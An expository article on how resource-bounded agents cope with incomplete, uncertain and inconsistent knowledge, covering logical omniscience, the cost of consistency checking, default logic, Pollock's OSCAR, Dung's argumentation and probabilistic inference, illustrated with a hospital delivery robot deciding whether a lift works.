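# How resource-bounded agents handle incomplete, uncertain and inconsistent knowledge

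## Why can a limited agent not keep its knowledge complete, certain and consistent?

A resource-bounded agent is a person, robot or program with too little computing power, memory and time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. Every agent with a body is resource-bounded because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, its senses have limited resolution, its processing speed is limited and its recall is imperfect. Such an agent usually also works under partial observation, meaning that at any moment it receives evidence about only part of the world's state. Philosophers, logicians and AI researchers study how such an agent should form beliefs, how firmly and for how long it should hold them, and what it should do when they conflict.

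In this field, a belief is a statement that the agent has stored and uses in its reasoning, whether or not the statement is true. The term does not imply that the agent has an inner life, so an entry in a robot's database counts as a belief.

At 9:00, a delivery robot in a hospital looks at the east lift and stores the belief that it works. The robot then plans a delivery that depends on the lift. When it arrives with the parcel, it finds an out-of-order notice on the lift. The lift may have broken down since 9:00, the robot may have misjudged what it saw, or the notice may be left over from last week's repair. The robot can't tell from its memory which explanation is right, but it still has to take the parcel up.

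### Gaps, errors and contradictions

Knowledge is incomplete when the agent has stored no answer to a question it needs to answer. The reason is often partial observation. For example, a delivery robot has not been to the fourth floor today, so it has no belief about whether the corridor there is clear. Limited computation also leaves gaps. A robot with a perfect map and a list of twenty deliveries has all the information it needs to work out the quickest order, but it may still have no answer because it has not had time to compare the possible orders.

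Knowledge is uncertain when the agent has an answer but the answer may be wrong. Sensors misread, and even good evidence usually doesn't guarantee the belief that an agent forms from it. For example, the robot saw the lift run at 9:00, but it needs to know whether the lift will run when it gets there. The more the world changes in between, the less the evidence supports the belief. *Now that I Have a Good Theory of Uncertainty* (Bonissone, 2013), which dates from the late 1980s, describes tasks in which the surroundings change about as fast as the agent can refine its answer, such as air traffic control and the diagnosis of aircraft engines in flight. In such tasks, a careful conclusion can be out of date by the time the agent reaches it.

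Knowledge is inconsistent when the agent has stored answers that cannot all be true. This happens when sources conflict, as the notice conflicts with what the robot saw, or when the agent keeps an old belief after adding the newer one that should have replaced it. "The east lift worked at 9:00" and "the east lift is out of order at 10:00" are compatible. The robot has a contradiction only if it stored "the east lift works" without a time, or assumed that what was true at 9:00 would stay true. Limited computation lets contradictions persist, because an agent cannot notice that two beliefs conflict if it has never compared them.

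### The reasoner without limits

Formal theories of knowledge have mostly described an agent without these problems, one that believes every logical consequence of its beliefs and never contradicts itself. A statement is a logical consequence of some premises when it is true on every interpretation that makes all the premises true. For plain yes-or-no statements, an interpretation assigns "true" or "false" to each one.

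Logical omniscience means believing all the consequences of one's beliefs. In epistemic logic, the branch of logic concerned with knowledge and belief, it follows from defining knowledge as whatever is true in every world the agent considers possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who cannot see her yard and wonders whether there is a hen in it and whether there is a dog. These two yes-or-no facts allow four possible worlds. Zoe hears clucking, which rules out the two worlds without a hen, so she knows that there is a hen. Whatever follows from "there is a hen" is also true in both remaining worlds, so Zoe knows that as well, however long the chain of reasoning. She also knows every theorem of logic, since theorems are true in all worlds. As long as at least one world remains, she cannot know two things that contradict each other.

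Jaakko Hintikka, the philosopher whose 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* founded this approach, recognized from the start that a person who knows one thing may fail to see that it entails another, particularly if both are complicated. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, had been an open problem since 1859, as Basu and Sabin (2026) recount in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof made with the help of the AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct. Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The hypothesis therefore followed from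 principles that mathematicians already accepted, which a logically omniscient agent would have known but they did not.

Defenders of the ideal reply that a theory of perfect reasoners might set a standard for real ones to approach as best they can, and was never meant to describe them. They compare it to physics, where theorists begin with frictionless bodies and add friction later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two objections. Many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final, whereas physicists do go on to add the friction. It is also unclear whether a being with instant access to every consequence of its beliefs reasons at all. A more technical defence, awareness logic, separates an agent's implicit knowledge, which includes all the consequences of what it knows, from its explicit knowledge, which includes only those it is aware of. This avoids the absurd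 claim that an agent explicitly knows every consequence, but it is of limited use to the robot, which can act only on explicit knowledge and has to decide which consequences are worth the time it takes to derive them.

### What a consistency check costs

The gap between the ideal and any real agent is easy to calculate. With n independent yes-or-no facts, there are 2^n possible states of the world: four for Zoe's two facts, 1,024 for ten, and more than a million for twenty. Christopher Cherniak, a philosopher who wrote on the limits of human rationality in the 1980s, applied this arithmetic to the modest-sounding demand that people's beliefs be consistent. For 140 logically independent beliefs, there are about 1.4 × 10^42 combinations to check. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all. That figure assumes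 the machine checks some 2 × 10^24 combinations per second.

The encyclopedia mistakenly describes these combinations as pairs of beliefs. A stock of 140 beliefs has only 9,730 pairs, which a computer could compare almost instantly, but comparing pairs is not enough. Suppose the robot believes that the parcel is on the ground floor or the third floor, that it is not on the ground floor, and that it is not on the third. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but not all three. A full check has to look for an assignment of "true" and "false" that satisfies the whole stock at once, and there are 2^140 possible assignments.

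Clever methods can skip most of the combinations, so the large number does not by itself prove that the task is hopeless. But Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that deciding whether a set of propositional beliefs (beliefs built from yes-or-no statements with "and", "or" and "not") is consistent is an NP-complete problem. In complexity theory, NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Basu and Sabin compare this to a Sudoku, which takes seconds to check and much longer to solve. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every other problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open on 28 November 2026. Most computer scientists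 believe that no such method exists.

This result concerns the worst case. Programs that test for consistency solve many large practical problems in seconds, and a hospital robot may never run into a hard one. But it has no guarantee that the next check will finish before the lift doors close. The problem is harder still if the robot's beliefs also contain words such as "all" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide what follows from what in the standard logic of such statements, even with unlimited time.

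### Why classical logic makes the defects worse

An agent could perhaps tolerate gaps, errors and occasional contradictions if its logic limited the damage. Classical logic, the system that university courses almost always teach, has two properties that increase it.

One of them is monotonicity, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* writes Cn(Γ) for everything that follows from the premises Γ. Any statement in Cn(Γ) is also in Cn(Γ ∪ Γ′), for any extra premises Γ′. This follows from the definition of consequence, because new premises can only narrow the range of interpretations under consideration, and a statement that was true on all of them is still true on those that remain. Monotonicity suits mathematics, where a theorem should stay proved, but it causes trouble for the robot. Suppose the robot reasons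 from "the east lift worked at 9:00" and "a lift that works at 9:00 works all morning" to "the east lift works at 10:00". It then reads the notice and adds "the east lift does not work at 10:00". The old conclusion still follows. To remove it, the robot must delete one of its premises, and classical logic does not indicate which.

Meanwhile its beliefs contradict each other, and this brings in the other property, explosion: from a contradiction every statement follows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* gives the pattern as an inference from A and not-A to any B whatever. It takes two steps, each of which looks harmless:

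1. From "the east lift works", infer "the east lift works or the pharmacy is on fire". An "or" statement is true if either half is.
2. From that and "the east lift does not work", infer "the pharmacy is on fire". If one half is false, the other must be true.

The robot could prove in the same way that the pharmacy is not on fire. Explosion concerns what follows from a set of beliefs, so it holds even though a real program would run out of time before deriving all of this. As a result, classical consequence no longer separates good conclusions from bad ones. Conflicting beliefs about one lift have made the robot's conclusions about pharmacies, batteries and patients unreliable, and because classical logic is monotonic, adding information cannot fix this.

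According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (Priest, Tanaka and Weber, 2026), nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed explosion. It became standard only towards the end of the nineteenth century, when logic took mathematical form. Today, most of the standard alternatives to classical logic are explosive too.

### The assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources

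One response is to treat the limits as the normal condition of an intelligent system and to design for them from the start. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University and the designer of the reasoning system NARS, calls this starting point the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang (2004), in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, spells it out as three properties:

- **Finite.** The system's capacity to process information is constant, so it cannot count on having enough processor time or storage for everything that its tasks require.
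- **Real-time.** Every task comes with a time requirement, and new tasks may arrive while the system is still busy with old ones.
- **Open.** The system must accept any knowledge or question that its language can express. New knowledge may therefore contradict old knowledge, and the answer to a question may not follow from anything in memory.

By contrast, a system with sufficient knowledge and resources can deduce every answer it needs from what it knew at the outset, and it has the time and space to do so without approximation. Wang observes that people accept these conditions when they work inside a mathematical theory, and that the usual account of truth in formal logic presupposes a description of the world that is consistent, complete, accurate and static. He goes further in a later paper, *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011), where he claims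 that minor revisions or extensions of the traditional models cannot produce a theory for systems with insufficient knowledge and resources. That claim is open to dispute, and much of the research on defaults and belief change takes the opposite approach, starting from classical logic and altering only what it must.

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, an architecture for systems that control machinery such as robots and power grids. The report treats Wang's assumption as an engineering requirement and adds that the environment is only partially observable and changes continuously. Nivel and colleagues argue that a system in that position can acquire only an incomplete and possibly inconsistent picture of the world. Its knowledge must therefore be defeasible, which means reasonable to accept on present evidence but open to withdrawal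 when more arrives. The system must also hold that knowledge to a degree and for a limited period.

The report's argument is only a few lines long, and it supports some of its conclusions better than others. It follows directly that knowledge must be defeasible, since an agent that has seen only part of the world must expect surprises. The case for degrees is weaker, because an agent could keep all its beliefs open to withdrawal without grading any of them, even though evidence varies in strength. The time limit assumes that the world changes. In a hospital where nothing ever broke, a correct observation made at 9:00 would stay correct for good. The time limit also assumes that the world doesn't change too fast, since otherwise no observation would be worth storing. Nivel and colleagues assume that the environment is stable for long enough to show recurring patterns.

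More than twenty years earlier, Bonissone, who worked at General Electric on software to assist pilots and submarine commanders, had drawn up a list of requirements similar to AERA's from practical experience. A reasoning system for such work had to represent uncertain information, fill in missing information with defaults, retract conclusions that reliable new evidence contradicted, and track time and resources so that it could answer in time.

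At 9:00, the hospital robot should therefore store more than the sentence "the east lift works". It also needs to record when it made the observation, how much confidence the observation deserves and how long it may rely on it, and it needs a way to withdraw the plan if the belief turns out to be wrong. This requirement does not specify the confidence level or the time limit, or settle whether the robot should trust the notice over its own camera.

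## How can an agent draw a conclusion that later evidence may overturn?

The hospital robot must act before it is certain whether the east lift works, so it has to draw a conclusion that it may later take back. Philosophers call this defeasible reasoning, a term that H. L. A. Hart borrowed from the law in the late 1940s to describe contracts that bind unless some special condition defeats them. AI researchers call it nonmonotonic reasoning, because a new premise can remove an old conclusion.

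Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* shows how common such conclusions are with the example of someone standing between two clock towers. The observer reads 2:45 on one clock, turns round, reads 2:45 on the other, and reports that the clocks agree. The observer can't see both clocks at once, so the report assumes that the first clock did not jump in the meantime. That assumption rests on a default, a rule that allows a conclusion unless there is information against it.

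### Taking what is not on record to be false

The simplest default is the closed-world assumption, under which an agent takes a fact to be false if the agent's records do not imply it. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) illustrates this with an airline database. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that the flight does not fly that route. If the airline later adds the entry, the conclusion no longer follows.

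The assumption saves storage because in most domains false statements far outnumber true ones. In another of Reiter's examples, four teachers and three students make twelve possible pairings, of which only four hold. Without the assumption, the database would also have to list the eight that do not hold.

This requires the agent to assume that its records have no gaps. An airline can assume this about its own flights, but a robot under partial observation usually can't. If the robot has no record of a fault in the east lift, the lift may still have one that nobody has reported yet.

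The assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose the robot knows only that a parcel is on the ground floor or the third floor. Its records don't imply that the parcel is on the ground floor, so the robot concludes that the parcel isn't there. By the same reasoning, it concludes that the parcel isn't on the third floor. Together, these conclusions contradict what it knows. Reiter proved that this never happens if the database is consistent and Horn, meaning that none of its statements leaves open which of several positive facts is true.

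### Reiter's default logic

Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, then developed a logic for defaults in general. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, which became a journal article in 1980, treats default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject. A default has the form

A : B / C

and means that if the agent has derived A, and B is consistent with what it accepts, it may conclude C. A is the prerequisite and C is the conclusion. Reiter called B the justification, but "consistency condition" describes it better. A rule can have several of these conditions.

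At the lift, the robot is certain of two facts: it saw the lift working at 9:00, and at 10:00 there is an out-of-order notice on the door. It also has two defaults:

- **Sighting rule.** I saw the lift working : it works now / it works now.
- **Notice rule.** The lift has an out-of-order notice : it does not work now / it does not work now.

Both rules are normal defaults, which means that the consistency condition is the same as the conclusion.

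The phrase "consistent with what it accepts" is difficult to apply because what the robot accepts depends on which defaults it has already applied. Reiter's solution is to guess a complete set of beliefs, E, and then test it. The test starts from the certain facts and adds everything that follows from them in classical logic. It then applies each default whose prerequisite has already been derived and whose consistency condition does not contradict E, and repeats these steps until nothing new appears. If the result is exactly E, E is an extension, a set of beliefs that the agent can reasonably hold given its facts and defaults. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, write Γ(E) for the result of the test, so E is an extension exactly when E = Γ(E).

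Every extension consists of the certain facts, the conclusions of some of the defaults, and whatever follows from these. With two defaults the robot therefore has only four guesses to test:

| Guess: the two facts plus | Rules that the guess allows | Result of the test | Extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | both | the lift works and does not work | no |
| the lift works | sighting rule | the lift works | yes |
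| the lift does not work | notice rule | the lift does not work | yes |
| both conclusions | neither | the two facts only | no |

The test also excludes unsupported beliefs. If the robot added "the pharmacy is on fire" to its guess, no fact or rule would produce that statement, so the result would not match the guess. Both extensions are consistent, although the two rules conflict. But if the certain facts contradict each other, the only extension contains every statement, as in classical logic.

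The robot still has to choose. A cautious (sceptical) agent believes only what is in every extension. It would have no belief about whether the lift works, so it would have to press the button or ask someone. A bold (credulous) agent accepts what is in at least one extension. Both "works" and "does not work" pass that test, so to act, a bold agent must pick one extension and stay with it. Brewka and colleagues point out that in planning and diagnosis the extensions are useful in themselves, because each one is a different solution to the problem.

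Another option is to rank the rules. Zhang, in *Handling Defeasibilities in Action Domains*, uses the standard example of Tweety, a penguin and therefore a bird. One rule is that birds fly and another is that penguins do not. Zhang ranks the penguin rule higher, so the program drops the bird rule and concludes that Tweety does not fly. The hospital could rank notices above sightings in the same way, but somebody would have to supply that ranking, which would give the wrong answer whenever a notice was out of date.

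Default logic also deals with the missing parcel. It expresses the closed-world assumption as a set of defaults, one for each simple fact. Each default lets the agent conclude that its fact is false if that is consistent with the agent's other conclusions. Once the robot has concluded that the parcel is not on the ground floor, it can no longer consistently conclude that the parcel is not on the third. The result is two extensions, one for each floor, and no contradiction.

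### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

The robot might see the lift arrive with passengers inside, or it might learn that the notice dates from last week's repair. Pollock, a philosopher, distinguished these two kinds of evidence in 1970. Both are defeaters, meaning information that removes the support for a conclusion. A rebutting defeater, such as the lift's arrival, is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater, such as the notice's date, breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion without giving any reason to think that the conclusion is false.

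In *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, Pollock explains the difference between rebutting and undercutting a conclusion with the example of an object that looks red. Other evidence that the object is not red rebuts the conclusion that it is. Learning that red lamps are shining on the object undercuts the conclusion, because red light can make an object look red when it isn't.

A lift that is broken at 10:00 is a rebutting defeater for the inference from "it worked at 9:00" to "it works now". The date on the notice is an undercutting defeater for the inference from the notice to "it does not work". An old notice is no evidence that the lift works, since the lift might have broken down again this morning. Once the robot has read the date, its belief that the lift works depends entirely on what it saw at 9:00. Without that observation, it would have no reason to believe either that the lift works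 or that it doesn't.

The notice rule as written cannot represent this. It requires only that "it does not work" be consistent with the robot's beliefs, and the date on the notice doesn't contradict that. The rule needs a second consistency condition, "the notice is current", so it is no longer a normal default. Finding the date then blocks the rule and leaves a single extension, in which the lift works.

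### How OSCAR builds and judges arguments

Pollock implemented his theory in OSCAR, a program for general defeasible reasoning. OSCAR's rules are general patterns of reasoning, which Pollock calls reason-schemas, whereas Reiter's defaults often state facts about a particular domain, such as that birds fly. One reason-schema lets the program move from perceiving something to believing it. Another lets it infer "this is a B" from "most A's are B's" and "this is an A". A third lets it assume that what was true a moment ago is still true.

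OSCAR reasons in two directions. It works forwards from its perceptions and backwards from the questions that its planner needs answered, so it does not have to draw every conclusion it could. For the question "does the east lift work now?", a robot running OSCAR might build three arguments:

- **A, the sighting argument.** I perceived the lift working at 9:00, so it worked at 9:00, so it works now.
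- **B, the notice argument.** The lift has an out-of-order notice and most such notices are accurate, so the lift does not work now.
- **C, the date argument.** The maintenance log records this notice under last week's repair, so in this case the notice is no guide to the state of the lift.

The program records the arguments and the defeat relations between them in a network called an inference graph. A and B rebut each other because their conclusions conflict. C undercuts B, and nothing attacks C.

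OSCAR then labels an argument "undefeated" if every argument that defeats it is labelled "defeated", and "defeated" if at least one of them is labelled "undefeated". The program considers each way of labelling as many arguments as possible without breaking these rules, and it accepts an argument only if it is undefeated in all of them.

With only A and B, there are two such labellings. In one, A is undefeated and B is defeated, and in the other the reverse holds. Neither argument is undefeated in both, so the robot should have no belief about the lift. Pollock compares this to hearing from one reliable person that it is raining and from another that it isn't. Adding C to the graph leaves only one labelling. C is undefeated because nothing attacks it, so B is defeated and A is undefeated. The robot should now believe that the lift works.

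OSCAR and cautious default logic agree in these cases but can disagree in others. Suppose that if the lift works, the parcel will normally arrive by noon, and that if it doesn't, a porter will normally carry the parcel upstairs by noon. When A and B conflict, both extensions contain "the parcel will arrive by noon", so a cautious default reasoner accepts it. Pollock does not, because he requires at least one argument that is undefeated throughout, and every argument here depends on a disputed claim about the lift. His requirement seems too strict for the nurse waiting for the parcel, because the robot has reason to expect it by noon either way.

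Default logic does worse with arguments that defeat themselves. If the robot trusts a notice that reads "Notices in this building are unreliable", it should not trust that notice. In default logic, a rule of this kind can leave the whole theory without an extension, so the robot would also have no usable conclusions about its battery or the corridors. OSCAR's labellings may leave the argument based on the notice without a label, so the robot can keep its conclusions about the battery and the corridors.

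Pollock admits that these rules give the right answers only when all reasons are equally strong. If one witness is much more reliable than the other, we should believe the more reliable one. He proposed several ways to account for the strength of reasons and changed his mind about them more than once.

### Dung's abstract argumentation

In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to do this kind of calculation without considering what the arguments are about, using only a list of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. The grounded set, which Dung called the grounded extension, contains the arguments that an agent can accept on the most cautious view. To compute it, the agent starts with an empty set, finds every argument the set defends, makes these the new set, and repeats until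 the set stops changing.

In the lift example, A and B attack each other and C attacks B. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only arguments that have no attackers. C is the only one, and the set becomes {C}.
2. {C} attacks B, which is A's only attacker. It therefore defends A, and the set becomes {A, C}.
3. {A, C} defends A and C and nothing else. The set has stopped changing, so {A, C} is the grounded set.

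Without C, every argument has an attacker, so the calculation stops at once with the empty set and the robot has no belief about the lift. The robot also ends up with no belief about the lift if it finds a fourth argument, D, that the log entry is about the west lift. D attacks C and nothing attacks D, so the grounded set is {D}.

Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, report that Dung proved the method Pollock published in 1987 gives the grounded set, as long as no argument defeats itself. Pollock's later labelling method corresponds to what Dung called preferred semantics, which looks for labellings that accept as many arguments as possible.

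Oddly, the later method treats a loop of two accusations differently from a loop of three. In an example from Prakken and Horty, Albert testifies that a suspect hit the victim and Donald testifies that he did not. Albert and Bob also accuse each other of being unreliable. This gives two maximal labellings, one that favours Albert and one that favours Donald, so we should believe neither. If instead Albert accuses Bob, Bob accuses Carole, and Carole accuses Albert, the loop can't be labelled consistently. Albert's testimony then fails, and we should believe Donald. Pollock came to think that it should not matter whether the loop has two members or three. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon defends the difference, arguing that a loop of two is a dilemma and a loop of three is a paradox. The grounded set includes neither Albert's testimony nor Donald's in either case, so the difference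 doesn't arise.

Prakken and Horty also warn that Dung's theory is useful only when combined with an account of how arguments are built and why they attack each other. Dung's method takes the list of attacks as given, so the robot must first work out that an old date undercuts a notice.

### Acting before the reasoning ends

All these calculations start with the full set of arguments, but an agent finds its arguments one at a time. Suppose the log entry about the notice is in the robot's memory, among thousands of others that it has not looked at today. When the robot reads the notice, it builds argument B first and believes that the lift does not work. It then recalls what it saw at 9:00 and builds A, so it gives up that belief and has none to replace it. After a longer search it finds the log entry, builds C, and believes that the lift works. It has changed its mind twice since reading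 the notice, without receiving any new evidence.

Pollock therefore calls a belief justified if it has an argument that is undefeated given the reasoning the agent has done so far. A belief is warranted if it would still be undefeated after the agent had built every possible argument from its present evidence. In the example, the robot was at first justified in believing that the lift did not work, but the belief was never warranted.

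If an agent reasons in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", there is usually no program that can list all the warranted beliefs and nothing else. Pollock proved that a program can do something weaker if its reason-schemas meet certain conditions. Each belief's status eventually stops changing, with warranted beliefs ending up justified and unwarranted ones unjustified. However, the program can't detect when a belief's status has become final, and there is no limit on how long that may take.

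An agent that waited for warrant might therefore never act, so Pollock concludes that it must act on the beliefs that are justified now. The weakness of this advice is that it does not distinguish a justified belief the agent has checked for an hour from one it has just formed. Before a risky delivery, the robot also needs to know how hard it has looked for defeaters.

### Do defaults save computation?

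People often defend defaults as a way to save effort. When the robot assumes that the lift works without checking the motor, cables and power supply, it saves observation and storage. Brewka and colleagues report that default logic can express some bodies of knowledge exponentially more briefly than classical logic.

Using defaults does not, in general, reduce the computation an agent needs. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that the main problems of propositional default logic are harder than those of classical propositional logic, on standard assumptions in complexity theory. Deciding whether a set of facts and defaults has an extension, or whether a statement is in at least one extension, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Σ₂ᵖ is a class above NP that contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could get the answer to any NP problem in one step. Deciding whether a statement is in every extension,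 as a cautious agent must, is complete for the complementary class, Π₂ᵖ. If the language includes "all" and "some", no procedure is guaranteed to confirm every statement that follows.

The extra difficulty has two sources. Each time the agent applies a default, it has to check that the rule's condition is consistent with its other beliefs, which is already a hard problem in classical logic. It also has to find the right combination of defaults to apply. According to Brewka and colleagues, the problem would still be as hard as an NP-complete one even if every classical check took a single step.

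One option is to restrict the rules, for example to normal defaults, which always have at least one extension. The agent can find one by going through its rules in any order and applying each rule that fits what it has accepted so far. With twenty rules, this takes at most a few hundred rule checks. But Stillman (1992) proved in *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics* that, even when all the defaults are normal, deciding whether a particular statement is in some extension is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and deciding whether it is in all of them is Π₂ᵖ-complete. A bold agent that accepts any extension can therefore work much faster than a cautious one that must consider them all.

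Stronger restrictions reduce computation further. Defeasible logic uses simple "if" rules with exceptions and priorities, and Michael Maher proved in 2001 that a computer can work out all the conclusions in time proportional to the size of the rule set. Dung's grounded set is also quick to compute once the agent has the list of attacks, because each round either adds an argument or ends the calculation. However, the agent loses expressive power. Defeasible logic, for example, cannot state directly that the parcel is on the ground floor or the third.

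Another reply is to let the agent stop early. *Defeasible Decisions* (Loui 2013), which dates from around 1990, applies this idea to choosing an action. Loui considers whether to rent an Alfa Romeo on a work trip, with a 40 per cent chance that the department will pay. Taking into account only the cost and the pleasure of driving it, he values the Alfa at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it does not. Its expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4, which is higher than the 2 he assigns to an economy car. He then considers how the head of department will react, which lowers the two values to 8 and −4 and the expected value to 0.8, so the economy car becomes the better choice. If he had run out of time after the first calculation, he would still have had an answer and a reason for it.

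The agent still has to decide when to stop. To decide well, it might have to reason about its own reasoning, then about that reasoning, and so on. Loui answers that at some level the agent has to accept the risk of acting without further reasoning. That is reasonable for a decision about a rental car, but it doesn't guarantee how good the agent's conclusion will be when time runs out.

Early answers are also only as reliable as the defaults behind them. Lemos (2014), in *A normative account of defeasible and probabilistic inference*, imagines two experts who have to guess the colours of 100 swans in a dark room. Both know that 99 swans in 100 are white. One uses classical logic and gives no answer, because she cannot deduce the colour of any particular swan. The other reasons by default, answers "white", and wins. If the experts had unknowingly moved to a world where 99 swans in 100 were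 black, and each wrong answer cancelled a right one, the default reasoner would probably have lost. The robot's sighting rule carries the same risk. It works well in a hospital where the lifts rarely break down, but in a building where they fail every day, it will keep sending the robot to lifts that don't work.

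## How strongly should a belief be held when exact probabilities cost too much?

A default gives the robot a yes or a no about the east lift, or leaves it with no answer. Whether the trip is worth making also depends on how likely the lift is to work and how much time the robot would lose by being wrong. The standard way to represent the strength of a belief is to assign it a probability from 0 to 1 and update it as evidence arrives.

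### Belief states

The usual model of an agent that acts under partial observation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set of world states, a set of actions, a set of observations, a reward for each action in each state, and two tables of probabilities. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent then observes o. The agent never sees the state directly. Instead it keeps a belief state b, which gives every state s a probability b(s), and after each action and observation it calculates a new one:

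b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over all the old states gives the probability of s′ before the agent observes o. Multiplying by O increases the relative weight of states that make the observation likely. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that the robot reaches the lift with a probability of 0.8 that it works, a figure that already allows for the time since 9:00. A broken lift has a notice on it with probability 0.9. A working lift has one with probability 0.05, because staff sometimes forget to take a notice down. The robot sees a notice:

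- The lift works and has a notice: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.
- The lift is broken and has a notice: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The two add up to 0.22, so the new probability that the lift works is 0.04 / 0.22, or about 0.18. A cautious robot using defaults formed no opinion from the same two pieces of evidence. Probabilities resolve the conflict, but somebody has to supply the three numbers.

They also handle the undercutting defeater. If the maintenance log shows that the notice is left over from last week, the notice is equally likely to be there whether or not the lift has broken down since, so the probability goes back to 0.8.

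An agent can also learn from what it fails to see. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot is in a corridor of four squares running west to east. The third square is its goal and the other three look alike. The robot is equally likely to start on any of those three, and it tries to move east. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the robot the opposite way. If a wall blocks the move, the robot stays where it is. If it doesn't see the goal after one move, the probabilities of the first, second and fourth squares are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move without seeing the goal they are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736, so the robot has probably been at the east end all along.

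As Kaelbling and colleagues explain, a correctly calculated belief state contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the present state. An agent with little memory can therefore discard its old observations. It still needs all the probabilities in its belief state, not just the most likely state, because a robot that is 55 per cent sure of its position may need to stop and ask for directions, while one that is 99 per cent sure should drive on.

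### What exact inference costs

A belief state for twenty yes-or-no facts contains more than a million probabilities, and applying the formula directly takes about a trillion multiplications per observation. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that having to list every state individually is a weakness of their methods.

A Bayesian network is more compact. It links each fact to the few facts that directly influence it and stores a small table of probabilities for each fact. If no fact has more than three direct influences, twenty facts need at most 160 numbers.

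This saves storage, but it doesn't guarantee quick answers. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. This is because a network can encode the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no statements is consistent, as Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* explains. One way is to give each basic fact a probability of 0.5 and add a final node that is true exactly when all the statements are true. The final node's probability is the share of truth assignments that satisfy the whole set, so it is above zero only if the set is consistent. It is zero for the robot's three beliefs about the parcel's floor, which can't all be true.

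In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that guaranteeing the accuracy of approximate probabilities, which would be enough for a robot, is also NP-hard. An absolute approximation must lie within a fixed error ε of the true probability p, and a relative approximation must lie between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). Relative approximation is hard for the same reason as exact computation, because if p is zero the approximation must also be zero, so it shows whether the statements are consistent.

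Estimating a probability to within a given absolute error is NP-hard for any permitted error below 0.5, according to *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, a section of an AI textbook on artint.info. An agent can keep its error to at most 0.5 without any calculation by answering "0.5" to every question. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a smaller error on every network.

To see why, suppose a fast method always estimated probabilities with an error below 0.5. An agent could use it to find a truth assignment that satisfies a set of statements. It would start by estimating the probability that the first fact is true, given that all the statements are true. If the estimate is above 0.5, the real probability can't be zero, so the agent sets the fact to "true". Otherwise the real probability can't be one, so it sets the fact to "false". It then adds this choice to what is given and moves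 on to the next fact. After one estimate per fact, it has a complete assignment, which it can check quickly. If the assignment fails, the statements have no solution. The fast method would therefore solve an NP-complete problem.

These results concern the hardest networks. In a network with no loops, for instance, the time needed for an exact answer grows only in proportion to the size of the network's tables. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013, originally from 1992) argues that worst-case results are no reason to stop looking for faster methods, and describes a way to break up the most difficult parts of a network.

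### What practical approximations give up

When exact probabilities take too long to compute, programs often estimate them from random samples. The robot simulates the hospital many times, keeps the runs that match its observations, and uses the fraction of those in which the lift works as its estimate. If it has made no observations, it keeps every run, and about 740 runs bring the estimate within 0.05 of the true value at least 95 times in 100, whatever the size of the network. Observations make this much harder. If the robot's observations together had a probability of one in a million, it would keep only about one run in a million. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, identify probabilities close to zero as a particular problem for simulation.

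A robot with a deadline also needs to know how long sampling will take. In *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks* (2022, first published in 1990), Chavez and Cooper describe an algorithm that works out a limit on its running time in advance from the structure and contents of the network. The algorithm reaches the required accuracy with high probability but not certainty.

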